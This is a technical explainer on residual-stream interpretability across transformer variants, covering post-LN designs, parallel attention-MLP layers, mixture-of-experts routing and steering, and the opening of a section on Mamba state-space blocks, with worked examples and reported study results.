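Chen and Wei write that the great majority of modern language models use pre-LN, including GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA. So the unrolled sum is exact for most of the models that interpretability researchers study, and the main correction is the frozen scale.

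Post-LN is attracting new interest because the later blocks of a deep pre-LN network contribute little. Mix-LN uses post-LN in the lower layers and pre-LN above them. In the pre-LN layers, the residual stream is an ordinary sum that starts from the last post-LN output instead of the embedding. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) combines post-LN with a training schedule that gradually makes the network deeper.

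Chen and Wei's own design, KEEL, keeps post-LN but multiplies the old stream by the total number of blocks before adding each write, and normalises the block's input a second time. They report stable training at depths of more than 1,000 blocks and better results than pre-LN at every depth from 64 to 1,024. Trochelmann and colleagues could not reproduce the advantage in their setting, where KEEL reached a perplexity of 20.32 against 20.24 for pre-LN (lower is better). They consider KEEL less competitive at moderate depths, which would reconcile the two results. Their method, KiteNorm, scales each write down by the number of blocks and adds a training penalty whenever the variance of the stream exceeds one. It reached a perplexity of 19.08, against 24.81 for ordinary post-LN.

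The residual stream view fits these revivals better than the name post-LN suggests. Normalisation removes overall length, so multiplying the old stream by the number of blocks is equivalent to dividing the writes by that number. In the right-angle example with 24 blocks, either choice leaves the embedding with 98% of its length instead of 1/4096. Training can undo some of this by making the writes longer, so the 98% figure describes the design, not any trained model. KiteNorm also replaces the separate gain for each coordinate with a single number, so its normalisations scale every coordinate of a write equally. Apart from the mean subtraction, the write still points in the same direction when a later block reads it.

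## Attention and MLP run in parallel

Most transformers alternate attention blocks and MLPs. Each pair makes up a *layer*, and the MLP reads the stream after the attention block has written to it. Some models instead run the two blocks in parallel, so both read the same vector. The stream is still a sum, but the MLP can't read the output of the attention block in its own layer.

A standard pre-LN layer takes two steps:

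m = x + Attn(Norm(x))

y = m + MLP(Norm(m))

A parallel layer takes one:

y = x + Attn(Norm(x)) + MLP(Norm(x))

### Which models use it, and why

GPT-J, an open model from 2021, popularised the parallel layer, and *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) and *Pythia* (2023) adopted it from there. Google's language model PaLM and image model ViT-22B also use it (*Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, 2023), as does Cohere's *Command A* (2025). Of these models, Pythia matters most for interpretability, where researchers study it nearly as often as GPT-2. It is a suite of open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 public training checkpoints.

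Models use this design because it is faster. Large models split each block's weights across several chips, so each chip computes only part of the block's output. The chips must exchange these parts and add them up, an operation called an all-reduce, before the output can enter the stream. A sequential layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass. A parallel layer needs only one, because each chip can first add its own parts of the attention and MLP outputs. *GPT-NeoX-20B* reports that the parallel design increased throughput by 15% in the GPT-J codebase, with similar loss curves early in training.

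The model makers report no loss of quality from the parallel layout. *Ladder-residual* (2025) tested this by training standard and parallel models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens. It also proposes a third layout, the ladder, in which each block reads the stream without the output of the block just before it.

| Size | Layout | WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | Average benchmark accuracy |
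| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2B | Sequential | 18.54 | 59.98% |
| 1.2B | Parallel | 18.95 | 58.75% |
| 1.2B | Ladder | 18.42 | 58.92% |
| 3.5B | Sequential | 14.48 | 64.11% |
| 3.5B | Parallel | 14.96 | 63.03% |
| 3.5B | Ladder | 14.90 | 62.91% |

The parallel layout seems to lower accuracy by about one percentage point at both sizes. But a 70-billion-parameter model with parallel layers generated tokens faster than one with sequential layers. The speedup was 22% on eight GPUs with direct links between them, and 40% with those links switched off.

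### The five properties

Unrolling the parallel equation over L layers gives

x_L = x₀ + Σₗ [Attnₗ(Norm(xₗ)) + MLPₗ(Norm(xₗ))]

Every coefficient is one, so additivity holds exactly. Persistence also holds, because nothing rescales the stream between layers. The blocks still communicate only through residual streams, and the same list of blocks runs on every input.

Whether layers share coordinates is still an empirical question. Belrose and colleagues found that nearby layers share coordinates in Pythia 12B, which is a parallel model. Across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, tuned lens results also varied less between independently trained models than logit lens results did. The logit lens was heavily biased on GPT-Neo-2.7B, but that model is sequential, so the parallel layout can't have caused the bias.

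Normalisation is slightly easier to handle because both blocks read the same x, so an analyst needs one frozen scale per layer instead of two. This is true even of GPT-NeoX-20B, whose developers gave the two blocks separate layer normalisations by mistake. Both normalisations divide the same vector by the same number, and their different gains and biases fold into the weights that follow. The separate normalisations therefore didn't let the model compute anything new, which fits the developers' later finding, in small experiments, that they made no difference to performance.

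All of this depends on the layer still adding x. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* combines the parallel layout with a modified attention block that works without residual connections. In that design, each layer replaces the stream, so the embedding is no longer a term in the sum.

### What an MLP can no longer read

The three-block model from the worked example shows what is lost. Suppose its attention head and first MLP form a parallel layer, followed by the second MLP. The head still writes (0, 2), but the first MLP reads the embedding, (1, 0), instead of (1, 2), so its neuron stays off. The second MLP's neuron then stays off too, because the first coordinate never rises above 1. The final stream is (1, 2), and the logit is 4 instead of 8.

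A parallel model could still compute the original answer by placing the first MLP one layer after the head and the second MLP one layer after that. The computation would take three layers instead of two.

Some interpretability tools patch or decode the stream halfway through a layer, at the vector m above. In a parallel model, one can still calculate x + Attn(Norm(x)), but no block takes it as input, so there is nothing to patch. One can also still multiply the matrices to get virtual weights between a head and the MLP of its own layer, but these describe a connection that doesn't exist.

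In the last layer, no MLP can read what the attention heads write, so their output goes straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding. For these heads, direct logit attribution captures the whole effect on the logit at that position, apart from the change in the final normalisation scale. In a sequential model, the last MLP can still read those heads' output.

### Counting paths

Treat each attention block as one unit and each MLP as another. A path through a sequential layer can skip both blocks, pass through attention alone, pass through the MLP alone, or pass through attention and then the MLP. That makes four options per layer and 4^L paths through L layers. A parallel layer removes the last option, which leaves 3^L. Two layers have 16 paths in the sequential layout and 9 in the parallel one. With 24 layers the numbers are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ and 2.8 × 10¹¹, a thousandfold difference.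 (Because MLPs are non-linear, these are routes through the wiring, not separate terms in a sum.)

The 48 blocks of a 24-layer sequential model have 1,128 direct connections from an earlier block to a later one. The parallel layout removes 24 of these, about 2%. The thousandfold difference in the number of paths makes this change look bigger than it is, because most paths disappear only because a long path is likely to use at least one of the 24 removed connections. The drop in how many blocks can act one after another, from 48 to 24, is a more serious limit.

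The number of paths doesn't predict quality either. The ladder models did about as well as the parallel ones, even though they have fewer paths. A path through a ladder model can't use two neighbouring blocks, which leaves 8 paths for two layers and about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ for 24.

### How much sequential models use the connection

Losing the newest attention write would matter little if the MLPs of sequential models hardly used it. *First Attentions Last* (2025) found that in GPT-2 a single attention write has a limited effect on the MLP's input, because the stream already contains the attention outputs of all earlier layers. It concluded that the MLP may not always need the latest attention output.

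Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, derive the error from switching a layer to the parallel form. Let a be the attention write, and let M stand for the MLP together with its normalisation. The sequential output minus the parallel output is

M(x + a) − M(x) ≈ J a

where J is the matrix of M's first-order responses at x. The error is small if the attention write is short or if it points in directions to which the MLP barely responds. The approximation can fail for larger writes. In the three-block example the neuron is off at (1, 0), so J is zero and the formula predicts no error, but the true difference is (1, −1).

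They then measured the actual difference in trained models, relative to the length of the MLP's output, and used it to rank the layers. Rewiring 18 of the least sensitive layers of GPT-2-large raised its loss by 0.02, while rewiring four of the most sensitive raised it by 0.29. In Mistral-7B, rewiring eight insensitive layers raised the loss by 0.009, and rewiring four sensitive ones raised it by 0.71. So composition within a layer has little effect on loss in many layers but a large effect in a few.

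A small rise in average loss could still hide damage to particular skills. *Ladder-residual* rewired the upper half of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the ladder layout, and accuracy fell only from 68% to 63% on the multiple-choice test MMLU but from 85% to 11% on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K. Fine-tuning on 3 billion tokens brought both scores close to their original levels or above them. The model evidently didn't need the old wiring to do arithmetic, but its original weights relied on it. Rewiring a finished model therefore can't show what a model trained in parallel from the start would learn.

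### Circuits in Pythia

Researchers have used the usual tools to find circuits (the small sets of components and connections behind a behaviour) in parallel models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task they used, the prompt contains A B C D, some unrelated tokens, and then A B C again, and the model should predict D. They drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control, and extracted three circuits for each model in each of these five conditions.

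Makou and colleagues used ACDC, an automated form of activation patching. ACDC starts from a graph of every connection between components, replaces each connection's value with one from a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection if the output barely changes. The graph has to match how the model's blocks are arranged. Pythia-70m's graph has 1,324 connections. A sequential model of the same shape would have 48 more, because each of the eight heads in each of the six layers would also connect to that layer's MLP. After the original code failed on Pythia, they ran ACDC through a library with a setting for parallel blocks.

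In the four larger models, the circuits kept between 2.8% and 12.3% of the connections on average and recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on the band they came from. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to under 0.5% in the rest. The core mechanism is also familiar. Some heads attend to the previous token, and later *induction heads* use what those heads wrote to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The two kinds of head are in different layers, so the parallel layout doesn't interfere with this mechanism.

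The circuits for different frequency bands had different connections but worked similarly. Connections that ACDC had selected for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Even two extractions from the same band of Pythia-1.4b shared only about 39% of the connections found in either, compared with 37% for extractions from different bands.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) provides a second example, tracing how Pythia-1b makes a verb agree with its subject in number. Head 7 of layer 13 carries the number feature from the subject's position to the position of the prediction. Layers are numbered from 0 to 15, so only the MLPs of layers 14 and 15 can process its output. The study also finds two heads in layer 15 that attend from the prediction back to the subject, and no MLP can process their output.

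### Comparing Pythia with sequential models

Differences between Pythia's circuits and those of GPT-2, a sequential model, can't be attributed to the parallel layout alone, because the two models also differ in training data, tokeniser and position encoding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, used a gradient-based method to analyse twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. For the greater-than task, they found a narrow circuit made mostly of attention heads in GPT-2 and a broad one that relies on MLPs in Pythia. The method may also have affected this result, since the circuit that Hanna and colleagues found for the same task in GPT-2 included MLPs.

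A difference between one parallel model and one sequential model is weak evidence that the layout matters. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares Pythia 1B, a parallel model, with two sequential models, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. One of its four tasks is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The heads that mattered most were previous-token heads in Pythia, heads that suppress the repeated name in OLMo, and heads that copy the remaining name in OLMoE. Since the two sequential models differ from each other as well as from Pythia, the layout can't fully explain the differences and may not explain any of them.

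Mudarisov and colleagues froze several models and learned one multiplier for each MLP's write. The multipliers averaged 0.85 in GPT-2 and 0.92 in GPT-2-large, compared with 1.06 and 1.05 in two Pythia models. The layout may not explain this difference, because Mistral, which is sequential like GPT-2, averaged 1.01, closer to Pythia than to GPT-2.

Differences attributed to the training corpus may also come from the layout. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) describes its comparison of Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B as isolating the corpus. In OLMo, the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, while in Pythia it rose gradually. But besides their corpora, the models differ in the layout of attention and MLP, the number of heads per layer (16 in OLMo, 8 in Pythia) and the amount of training (about 3 trillion tokens for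 OLMo, 300 billion for Pythia).

Sonkar and Baraniuk (2023), in *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers*, come closer to isolating the effect of the layout. They initialised parallel versions of BERT-large and RoBERTa-large from the sequential weights and trained them further. Average scores on a set of language tasks fell from 89.6 to 89.5 for BERT and from 92.8 to 92.2 for RoBERTa, whose parallel version saw much less data. They also found that the parallel layout kept the vectors of different tokens about as spread out as the sequential one did. However, the parallel models may have inherited much of their internal organisation from the sequential weights. Both models are also post-LN, so merging the two blocks removes one of the two normalisations in each layer, and earlier writes are rescaled half as many times.

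No published study appears to have trained matched sequential and parallel models from scratch and then compared their circuits or lens readings. *Ladder-residual* trained suitable models but measured only their quality and speed. The comparison would need several training runs of each layout and several circuit extractions from each run. It would also have to test whether the circuits perform the same function, because two circuits extracted from a single Pythia model can differ in most of their connections.

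## Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces a transformer's MLP with many MLPs, called *experts*, and runs only a few of them on each token. A model can then hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, note that the ten highest-ranked models with published designs on the testing site Artificial Analysis all had such layers. The residual stream is still a sum, but the components that write to it vary from token to token.

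### From scores to a write

The layer first normalises the stream to get h = Norm(x). A *router*, usually a single matrix R with one row per expert, gives each expert a score, Rₑ·h. The k experts with the highest scores run, and a softmax turns the scores into weights, called *gates*. Each chosen expert computes Eₑ(h) as an ordinary MLP would, and the layer adds the weighted outputs to the stream:

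x′ = x + Σₑ gₑ(x) Eₑ(Norm(x))

Every expert outside the top k has a gate of zero. Some models also have a *shared expert*, which runs on every token without routing and adds its own term.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Run per token | Share that runs | Shared expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% | No |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | No |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | No |
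| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | No |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | Yes |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 512 | 10 | 2.0% | Yes |

A shared expert can be much larger than the routed ones. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists Gemma 4's shared expert at three times the width of its routed experts. Some models combine expert layers with other departures from the standard design. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, also has four residual streams, and *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) maps how the model's blocks use them.

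### Splitting a logit by expert

A mixture-of-experts layer is still one block that adds one vector to the stream, so additivity and persistence still hold exactly. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) checked this on two of IBM's Granite models and found that the sum of the writes matched the stream to about one part in ten million. The blocks also still communicate only through the streams, because each router computes its choices from the stream at its own layer.

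Direct logit attribution can be split further, by expert. If u is the unembedding direction of a token and s is the frozen scale of the final normalisation, expert e contributes gₑ u·Eₑ(h)/s to the logit, and these contributions sum exactly to the layer's. For example, let u = (2, 1) and s = 1. An expert with gate 0.6 and output (2, 0) contributes 2.4, and one with gate 0.4 and output (1, 3) contributes 2.0. The layer's combined output is (1.6, 1.2), which contributes 4.4. Gemma 4, like Gemma 2, normalises the layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the scale of that normalisation must also be frozen.

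Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used this kind of attribution to test one-sentence descriptions of what experts in OLMoE do. They generated 20 test phrases from each description and ranked all the experts in the layer by their contribution to the expected next word. In most cases the described expert ranked first or in the top eight. Ranking in the top eight is weak evidence, because only eight experts run and the rest contribute nothing. In the more informative control, which used phrases written for other experts, the router left the described expert out 80% of the time.

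### A changing list of components

In mixture-of-experts layers, the assumption of fixed components fails because different inputs can run different experts. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B can use any of about 1.4 trillion sets of eight experts, so two prompts rarely run the same network. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* encountered this problem when comparing what an MLP computes on two versions of a sentence. The comparison of whole-layer writes carried over to the Granite models unchanged, but the comparison inside the MLP was meaningless when the two versions went to different experts. The same problem arises in activation patching. An expert that ran on one input may have no activation on the other, so the researcher has to patch the whole layer's write or count the missing expert's write as zero.

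Virtual weights between two experts are still easy to compute, but they describe a working connection only when both experts run. Both must run on the same token unless attention carries the signal from one position to another. If routing in Qwen3-30B-A3B were even across experts and independent between layers, a given expert would run on one token in 16 and a given pair on one in 256. The earlier expert's gate, which depends on the input, also scales the connection.

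Routers add a new kind of virtual weight. Multiplying an expert's output matrix by a row of a later router shows how the expert's output raises or lowers a later expert's score. This connection is active whenever the first expert runs, since the later router scores every token.

Researchers can delete an expert in two ways. They can remove its term from the sum and leave the other gates unchanged, which measures what the expert contributed. Or they can bar the router from choosing it, so the next-ranked expert takes its place and the gates may change. This second method measures how the model behaves without that expert, and the effect can be much smaller than when only the term is removed.

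### A small vector that switches experts

An ordinary MLP is non-linear but continuous, so a small enough change in its input produces a small change in its output. A mixture-of-experts layer is discontinuous where two experts' scores cross.

Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, with top-1 routing, a gate of one and no normalisation. The stream has three coordinates. The first is A's score, the second is B's score, and the third is the logit of interest. A adds twice the second coordinate to the third, while B subtracts the second from the third. The stream enters as (1.00, 0.98, 0), so the router selects A by a margin of 0.02. A researcher then steers by adding a small amount to the second coordinate.

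| Run | Scores of A and B | Expert that runs | Logit | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 1.00, 0.98 | A | 1.96 | |
| Add 0.01 | 1.00, 0.99 | A | 1.98 | +0.02 |
| Add 0.04 | 1.00, 1.02 | B | −1.02 | −2.98 |
| Add 0.04, keep A | 1.00, 1.02 | A | 2.04 | +0.08 |

Based on the smaller vector's effect, the researcher would expect the larger vector to raise the logit by 0.08, but it lowers the logit by 2.98. This change is the sum of A's response to the vector (+0.08) and the effect of switching from A to B (−3.06).

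There is also more than one way to divide the change between the vector and the switch. If B had run both times, the vector would have changed the logit from −0.98 to −1.02, and the switch would account for the remaining −2.94. So the vector's effect is positive or negative depending on which expert the researcher holds fixed. Gradient-based methods, such as attribution patching, miss the switch because the choice of expert has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the crossing.

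Each switch matters less when more experts are used per token. When the lowest-scoring of the k selected experts, A, is replaced by the next-highest scorer, B, their scores are equal at that moment, so they have the same gate, g. The layer's write to the residual stream therefore jumps by g(E_B − E_A), where E_A and E_B are the two experts' outputs. *SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lowest of the eight gates averages 0.074 in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. But a steering vector can cause switches in many layers at once.

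### Holding the routing fixed

The usual remedy is to record which experts run without the intervention, then force the same experts to run with it. If the researcher also freezes the gates, the layer becomes a fixed weighted sum of ordinary MLPs. This is the frozen-coefficients technique again, and it gives the last row of the table.

Forcing the choice of expert hides any effect that works through routing. In the example, forcing A gives +0.08, but steering the model without forcing gives −2.98. A forced expert may also receive vectors that the router would have sent elsewhere and that the expert had little training on. Once a steered model writes different text, the original run no longer matches it, so the researcher has to run the unsteered model on the new text to get a reference.

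*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the switching by changing the steering vector instead. It removes the component of the vector that lies in the span of the router's rows, so adding the rest leaves every router score at that layer unchanged. The steered layer's output can still affect later routers, so at selected later layers the method takes the part of the residual stream that the router reads and resets it to its value on an unsteered run.

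The projection doesn't have to remove much, because a router can read at most one direction per expert. That is at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 32 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b. But if the router reads the useful direction, the projection removes that too. In the example above, it would delete the whole vector.

Four existing steering methods worked far more often on Mixtral when Zhang and colleagues kept the routing the model used without steering. Across six open models, their own method raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions, from 41.0% to 58.6%, compared with 42.2% for a standard steering method. Much of this gain came from a better way of estimating the steering vector, since the projected version reached only 46.5% when the vector was a simple difference of averages. In a test of editing single facts,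 the new fact became more likely than the old one in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8%. However, the share of neighbouring facts that the model still got right fell from 85.0% to 22.9%.

Marbut, Olson and Wheeler (2026) steered three open mixture-of-experts models and found, contrary to the previous result, that routing did not interfere with steering. Both findings could be right, because a steering vector changes the routing only if it overlaps with the directions the router reads and the experts' scores are close enough. Steering studies of these models should report how many expert choices changed.

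Switching also affects combined interventions. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) steered a model toward an expert for time words, which produced a 567% increase for that category. Simultaneously steering toward a geography expert in the same layer reduced the increase to 41%, because each vector shifts the scores of all the experts in that layer. When the second expert was in a different layer, the increase was still 513%.

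### Changing only the routing

The reverse experiment changes which experts run without changing their input. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) did this in Qwen3-30B-A3B by adding a constant to one expert's score at each layer in a range. For each layer, they picked the expert that most often ranked first on sample tokens.

In Python, a colon after a variable name introduces a type. When Athmaram and colleagues routed such colons through the experts that usually handle colons in clock times, the share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9% to 79%. With randomly chosen experts, it was 2%. Topics showed a weaker effect. Experts chosen using Chinese religious words made English religious words seven times as likely as random experts did, but the probability stayed below 1% and the generated text hardly changed. The effect on digits may have been larger because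 each digit makes more digits likely to follow. Forcing the experts on only the first four tokens still raised the share of digits to 60%.

The added constant raised the top-ranked expert's gate to about 0.96, far above its usual value of about 0.42. With the gate set to 0.42, the religion experts still made religious words 3.45 times as likely as in the unmodified model. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect vanished. Random experts never raised the probability above its normal level, so the effect depends on which experts are used.

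It is less clear that the model normally depends on these experts for the topic. Removing one religion expert that the router had chosen on its own lowered the probability of religious words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing a control expert, but the interval includes zero. The effect of forcing also varied between models, from 3.2 times the random level in Qwen1.5-MoE to 1.3 in OLMoE and 0.2 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Part of the variation comes from the gates, which always sum to one in Qwen but to about 0.4 in OLMoE, where the added constant raised the sum to 0.98.

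*Routing Sensitivity Without Controllability* (2026) similarly found that, in all the models it studied, demographic content in a prompt changed the routing, but changing the routing did not remove stereotypes from what the models wrote.

### The directions a router reads

Since the router is a matrix, only the part of h in the span of its rows can affect the scores. Ye and colleagues split h into this visible part and a remainder, which the chosen experts still process. In six models, they trained probes on each part to predict the top-ranked expert. Probes on the visible part correctly predicted the current layer's expert about 99% of the time but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Probes on the remainder correctly predicted the next layer's expert 65% to 75% of the time.

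Ye and colleagues conclude that experts use the remainder to prepare the next layer's routing signal, but some of the pattern follows from how the remainder is defined. Each layer has its own router, which reads a few dozen directions out of thousands. These are unlikely to coincide with the previous router's directions, so most of what the next router reads would fall in the remainder anyway. The probes also predict the *current* layer's expert from the remainder about 67% of the time, even though the remainder has no influence on that choice, which shows that a probe can succeed through correlation alone.

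*Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compared the directions a router reads with an equal number of the stream's highest-variance directions. In OLMoE, the router's directions recovered 99.8% of the expert choices, while the high-variance directions recovered 66.9%. But the high-variance part was easier to predict from one layer to the next (R² of 0.79 against 0.50). Neighbouring layers can therefore share coordinates in a mixture-of-experts model, much as they do in Pythia, while each router reads a different part of the stream. Keeping only the stream's highest-variance directions would lose much of the routing information.

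Ye and colleagues found that language, token identity and position are encoded mainly in the remainder, especially in the middle layers. Zhang and colleagues compared the routing of coding requests with and without a prefix that made the model decline them. The prefix barely changed the routing, whereas switching from coding to translation changed it a lot. So routers seem to respond more to what a prompt is about than to how the model will answer.

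Load balancing shapes these directions too. Training often includes a penalty for using some experts much more than others. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove in a simplified setting that this penalty makes the router ignore any direction that all tokens share. The direction raises every expert's score equally, which changes neither the ranking nor the gates. They saw signs of this in gpt-oss-20b but not in Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts without such a penalty. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, found that the router's row for an expert comes to match the expert's weights during training, and that balancing penalties weaken the match.

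### What experts specialise in

Studies disagree about whether each expert MLP specializes in a field such as medicine or law. Early studies counted how often the router chose each expert on text from different fields. Newer studies use finer measures and still disagree. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), for instance, used sparse autoencoder features to predict which experts would run.

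| Study | What the researchers measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Herbst and colleagues | Whether a language model can recognise an expert's texts from a one-sentence label (OLMoE, ERNIE 4.5, Qwen3) | Most labels have an F1 score above 0.8; experts do narrow tasks, such as closing LaTeX brackets |
| Lasy and colleagues | How many of about 50 clusters of meaning an expert's 20 most predictive features fall into | 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE; a single topic would give 1 and chance 16.6 |
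| Zhuo and colleagues | Which experts supply each feature of a layer's output (three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B) | One or two experts dominate 85% to 93% of features; at layer 30, one expert covers Java and another front-end web code |
| Ye and colleagues | Which tokens share a sequence of top-ranked experts over nine layers of gpt-oss-20b | Single experts are mixed, but sequences group words of similar meaning across languages |
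| Wang and colleagues | Overlap between the experts that run on different solutions to competition maths problems | About 60% for two models' solutions to one problem, no higher than for one model's solutions to different problems |

Some of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. Lasy and colleagues examined what makes the router choose an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues examined what the expert writes to the residual stream. Herbst and colleagues based their labels on the 20 text passages where the expert's weighted output had the largest norm. An expert could have one clear function on the tokens where its output is largest and still receive a mixture of other tokens, for which it outputs little.

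How much weight the router gives an expert is different from how much that expert contributes to a feature. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest gate averages 0.23, but the largest contributor to a feature supplies 51% of the positive contributions on average. This difference may also explain a result in *The Illusion of Specialization*, where Wang, Xu and colleagues found that a small "standing committee" of experts in three models receives most of the routing weight whatever the subject. Zhuo and colleagues found no such group when they counted features. The ten experts with the most features held at most 30% of the links between experts and features, so an expert that runs all the time need not dominate much of the output.

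Lasy and colleagues take the topic theory to predict that each expert will occupy a single cluster, but with 50 clusters, an expert that specializes in programming could easily occupy several. Their result therefore rules out specialization in very narrow topics more firmly than in broad ones. They do expect experts to mix subjects, because when a training batch covers few subjects, a penalty for using experts unevenly forces the router to spread each subject over many of them.

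The maths result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that experts specialise by subject. Wang and colleagues argue that, because the router is linear, tokens with similar streams must go to similar experts, so specialisation just reflects how the model arranges its streams. That arrangement depends on context and style as well as topic. At the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" activated largely the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap shrank in later layers. On current evidence, what experts write to the stream shows recognisable functions, usually much narrower than a subject such as biology. An expert's function can't be reliably inferred from how often the router picks it.

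### Whether expert neurons are less mixed

Models often represent more features than they have neurons, which is called *superposition*, so neurons in ordinary MLPs often respond to several unrelated things. An expert that handles only some of the tokens might need less superposition. In toy models trained on synthetic data, *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that experts represented features more cleanly than dense networks (those with a single MLP per layer).

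Herbst and colleagues tested this on 12 real language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a programming language, they trained classifiers that could each use only k neurons from one MLP or expert, and kept the best score from any MLP or expert in the model. Classifiers using a single neuron from an expert often scored close to the maximum, while those using one from a dense model did much worse. OLMoE, which uses about a billion parameters per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, did worse than models that run a smaller share.

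The comparison favours the experts in two ways. The best result is picked from all experts in all layers, so a mixture-of-experts model has many more chances to produce a good neuron. Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. They did this to study the expert on its own inputs, but it means the router had already done part of the sorting. A neuron that separates two kinds of token among those sent to one expert might not separate them in the whole text.

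*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) provides a preliminary sign that mixing remains. It traced which neurons influenced the output of Qwen3-Coder-Next and a Qwen3.5 model on 23 short prompts. Most of the influence came from a few experts, but in the handful of cases inspected, features seemed to be combinations of several neurons within an expert.

### Sparse autoencoders for expert layers

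A sparse autoencoder trained on the stream between layers needs no change, since that site exists for every token. The output of the whole expert layer is also a fixed site, and a feature there can be traced back to individual experts. Let wᵢ be the encoder's direction for feature i and bᵢ its bias. When the feature is active, its value is

fᵢ = wᵢ·Σₑ gₑ Eₑ(h) + bᵢ = Σₑ gₑ wᵢ·Eₑ(h) + bᵢ

so each expert has an exact share. Zhuo and colleagues trained autoencoders with about a million features on each of three layers and computed these shares over 1.5 billion tokens. They counted only positive shares, because a feature that some expert suppresses completely never shows up as active. Their map of who supplies what therefore leaves out the experts' role in turning features off.

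Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each of the 128 routed experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. When the router picks an expert, that expert's dictionary supplies up to four features. They trained an autoencoder, which reconstructs each expert's output from the output itself, and a *transcoder*, which predicts the output from the expert's input. For comparison, they also trained versions that assigned dictionaries at random or by the expert's rank among the eight the router picks.

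| How the dictionaries are assigned | Features stored | Variance explained, autoencoder | Variance explained, transcoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By expert | 65,536 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| By rank, large dictionaries | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| By rank, small dictionaries | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Expert identities shuffled for each text | 65,536 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

Assigning dictionaries by expert worked best, partly because each dictionary had less space to cover. Each expert has 704 neurons, so its outputs can span at most 704 of the stream's 2,816 dimensions. Even the best version left nearly half of the variance unexplained after ten million tokens of training. Bistras and Johnson did not test whether people can interpret the features, or whether the model still works when the reconstructions replace the real outputs.

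## State-space and other models recurrent over tokens

State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a fixed-size summary of the text so far, the *state*, which they update at each token. This makes them recurrent over tokens, whereas models that run the same layers repeatedly are recurrent over depth. An attention layer's key-value cache, by contrast, grows with the text because each token can draw on every earlier one. The residual stream over depth is unchanged, but information now moves between positions through the state instead of through attention.

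### Inside a Mamba block

A Mamba model is a stack of identical blocks, each of which does the work of both attention and an MLP. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, set out the steps. The block multiplies the normalised stream at each position by two matrices. The first product goes through a short convolution, which mixes each coordinate with the same coordinate at the last few tokens, and then through a non-linear function. Call the result uₜ for token t. The recurrence updates the state with it and reads from the state:

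hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜuₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Aₜ controls how much of the old state the block keeps, Bₜ controls where it writes the new input, and Cₜ controls what it reads out. Mamba also adds a multiple of uₜ directly to yₜ. The second product becomes a gate, gₜ, which multiplies yₜ coordinate by coordinate. An output matrix W then converts the result to the stream's width, and the block adds it to the stream.

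Mamba computes Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from the current token, so it can store some tokens and skip others. Aₜ is exp(−Δₜa), where Δₜ is a step size and a is a learned positive number, and Bₜ is proportional to Δₜ. A large step size erases most of the state and gives the new token a large weight. When the step size is zero, Aₜ is one and Bₜ is zero, so the state does not change.

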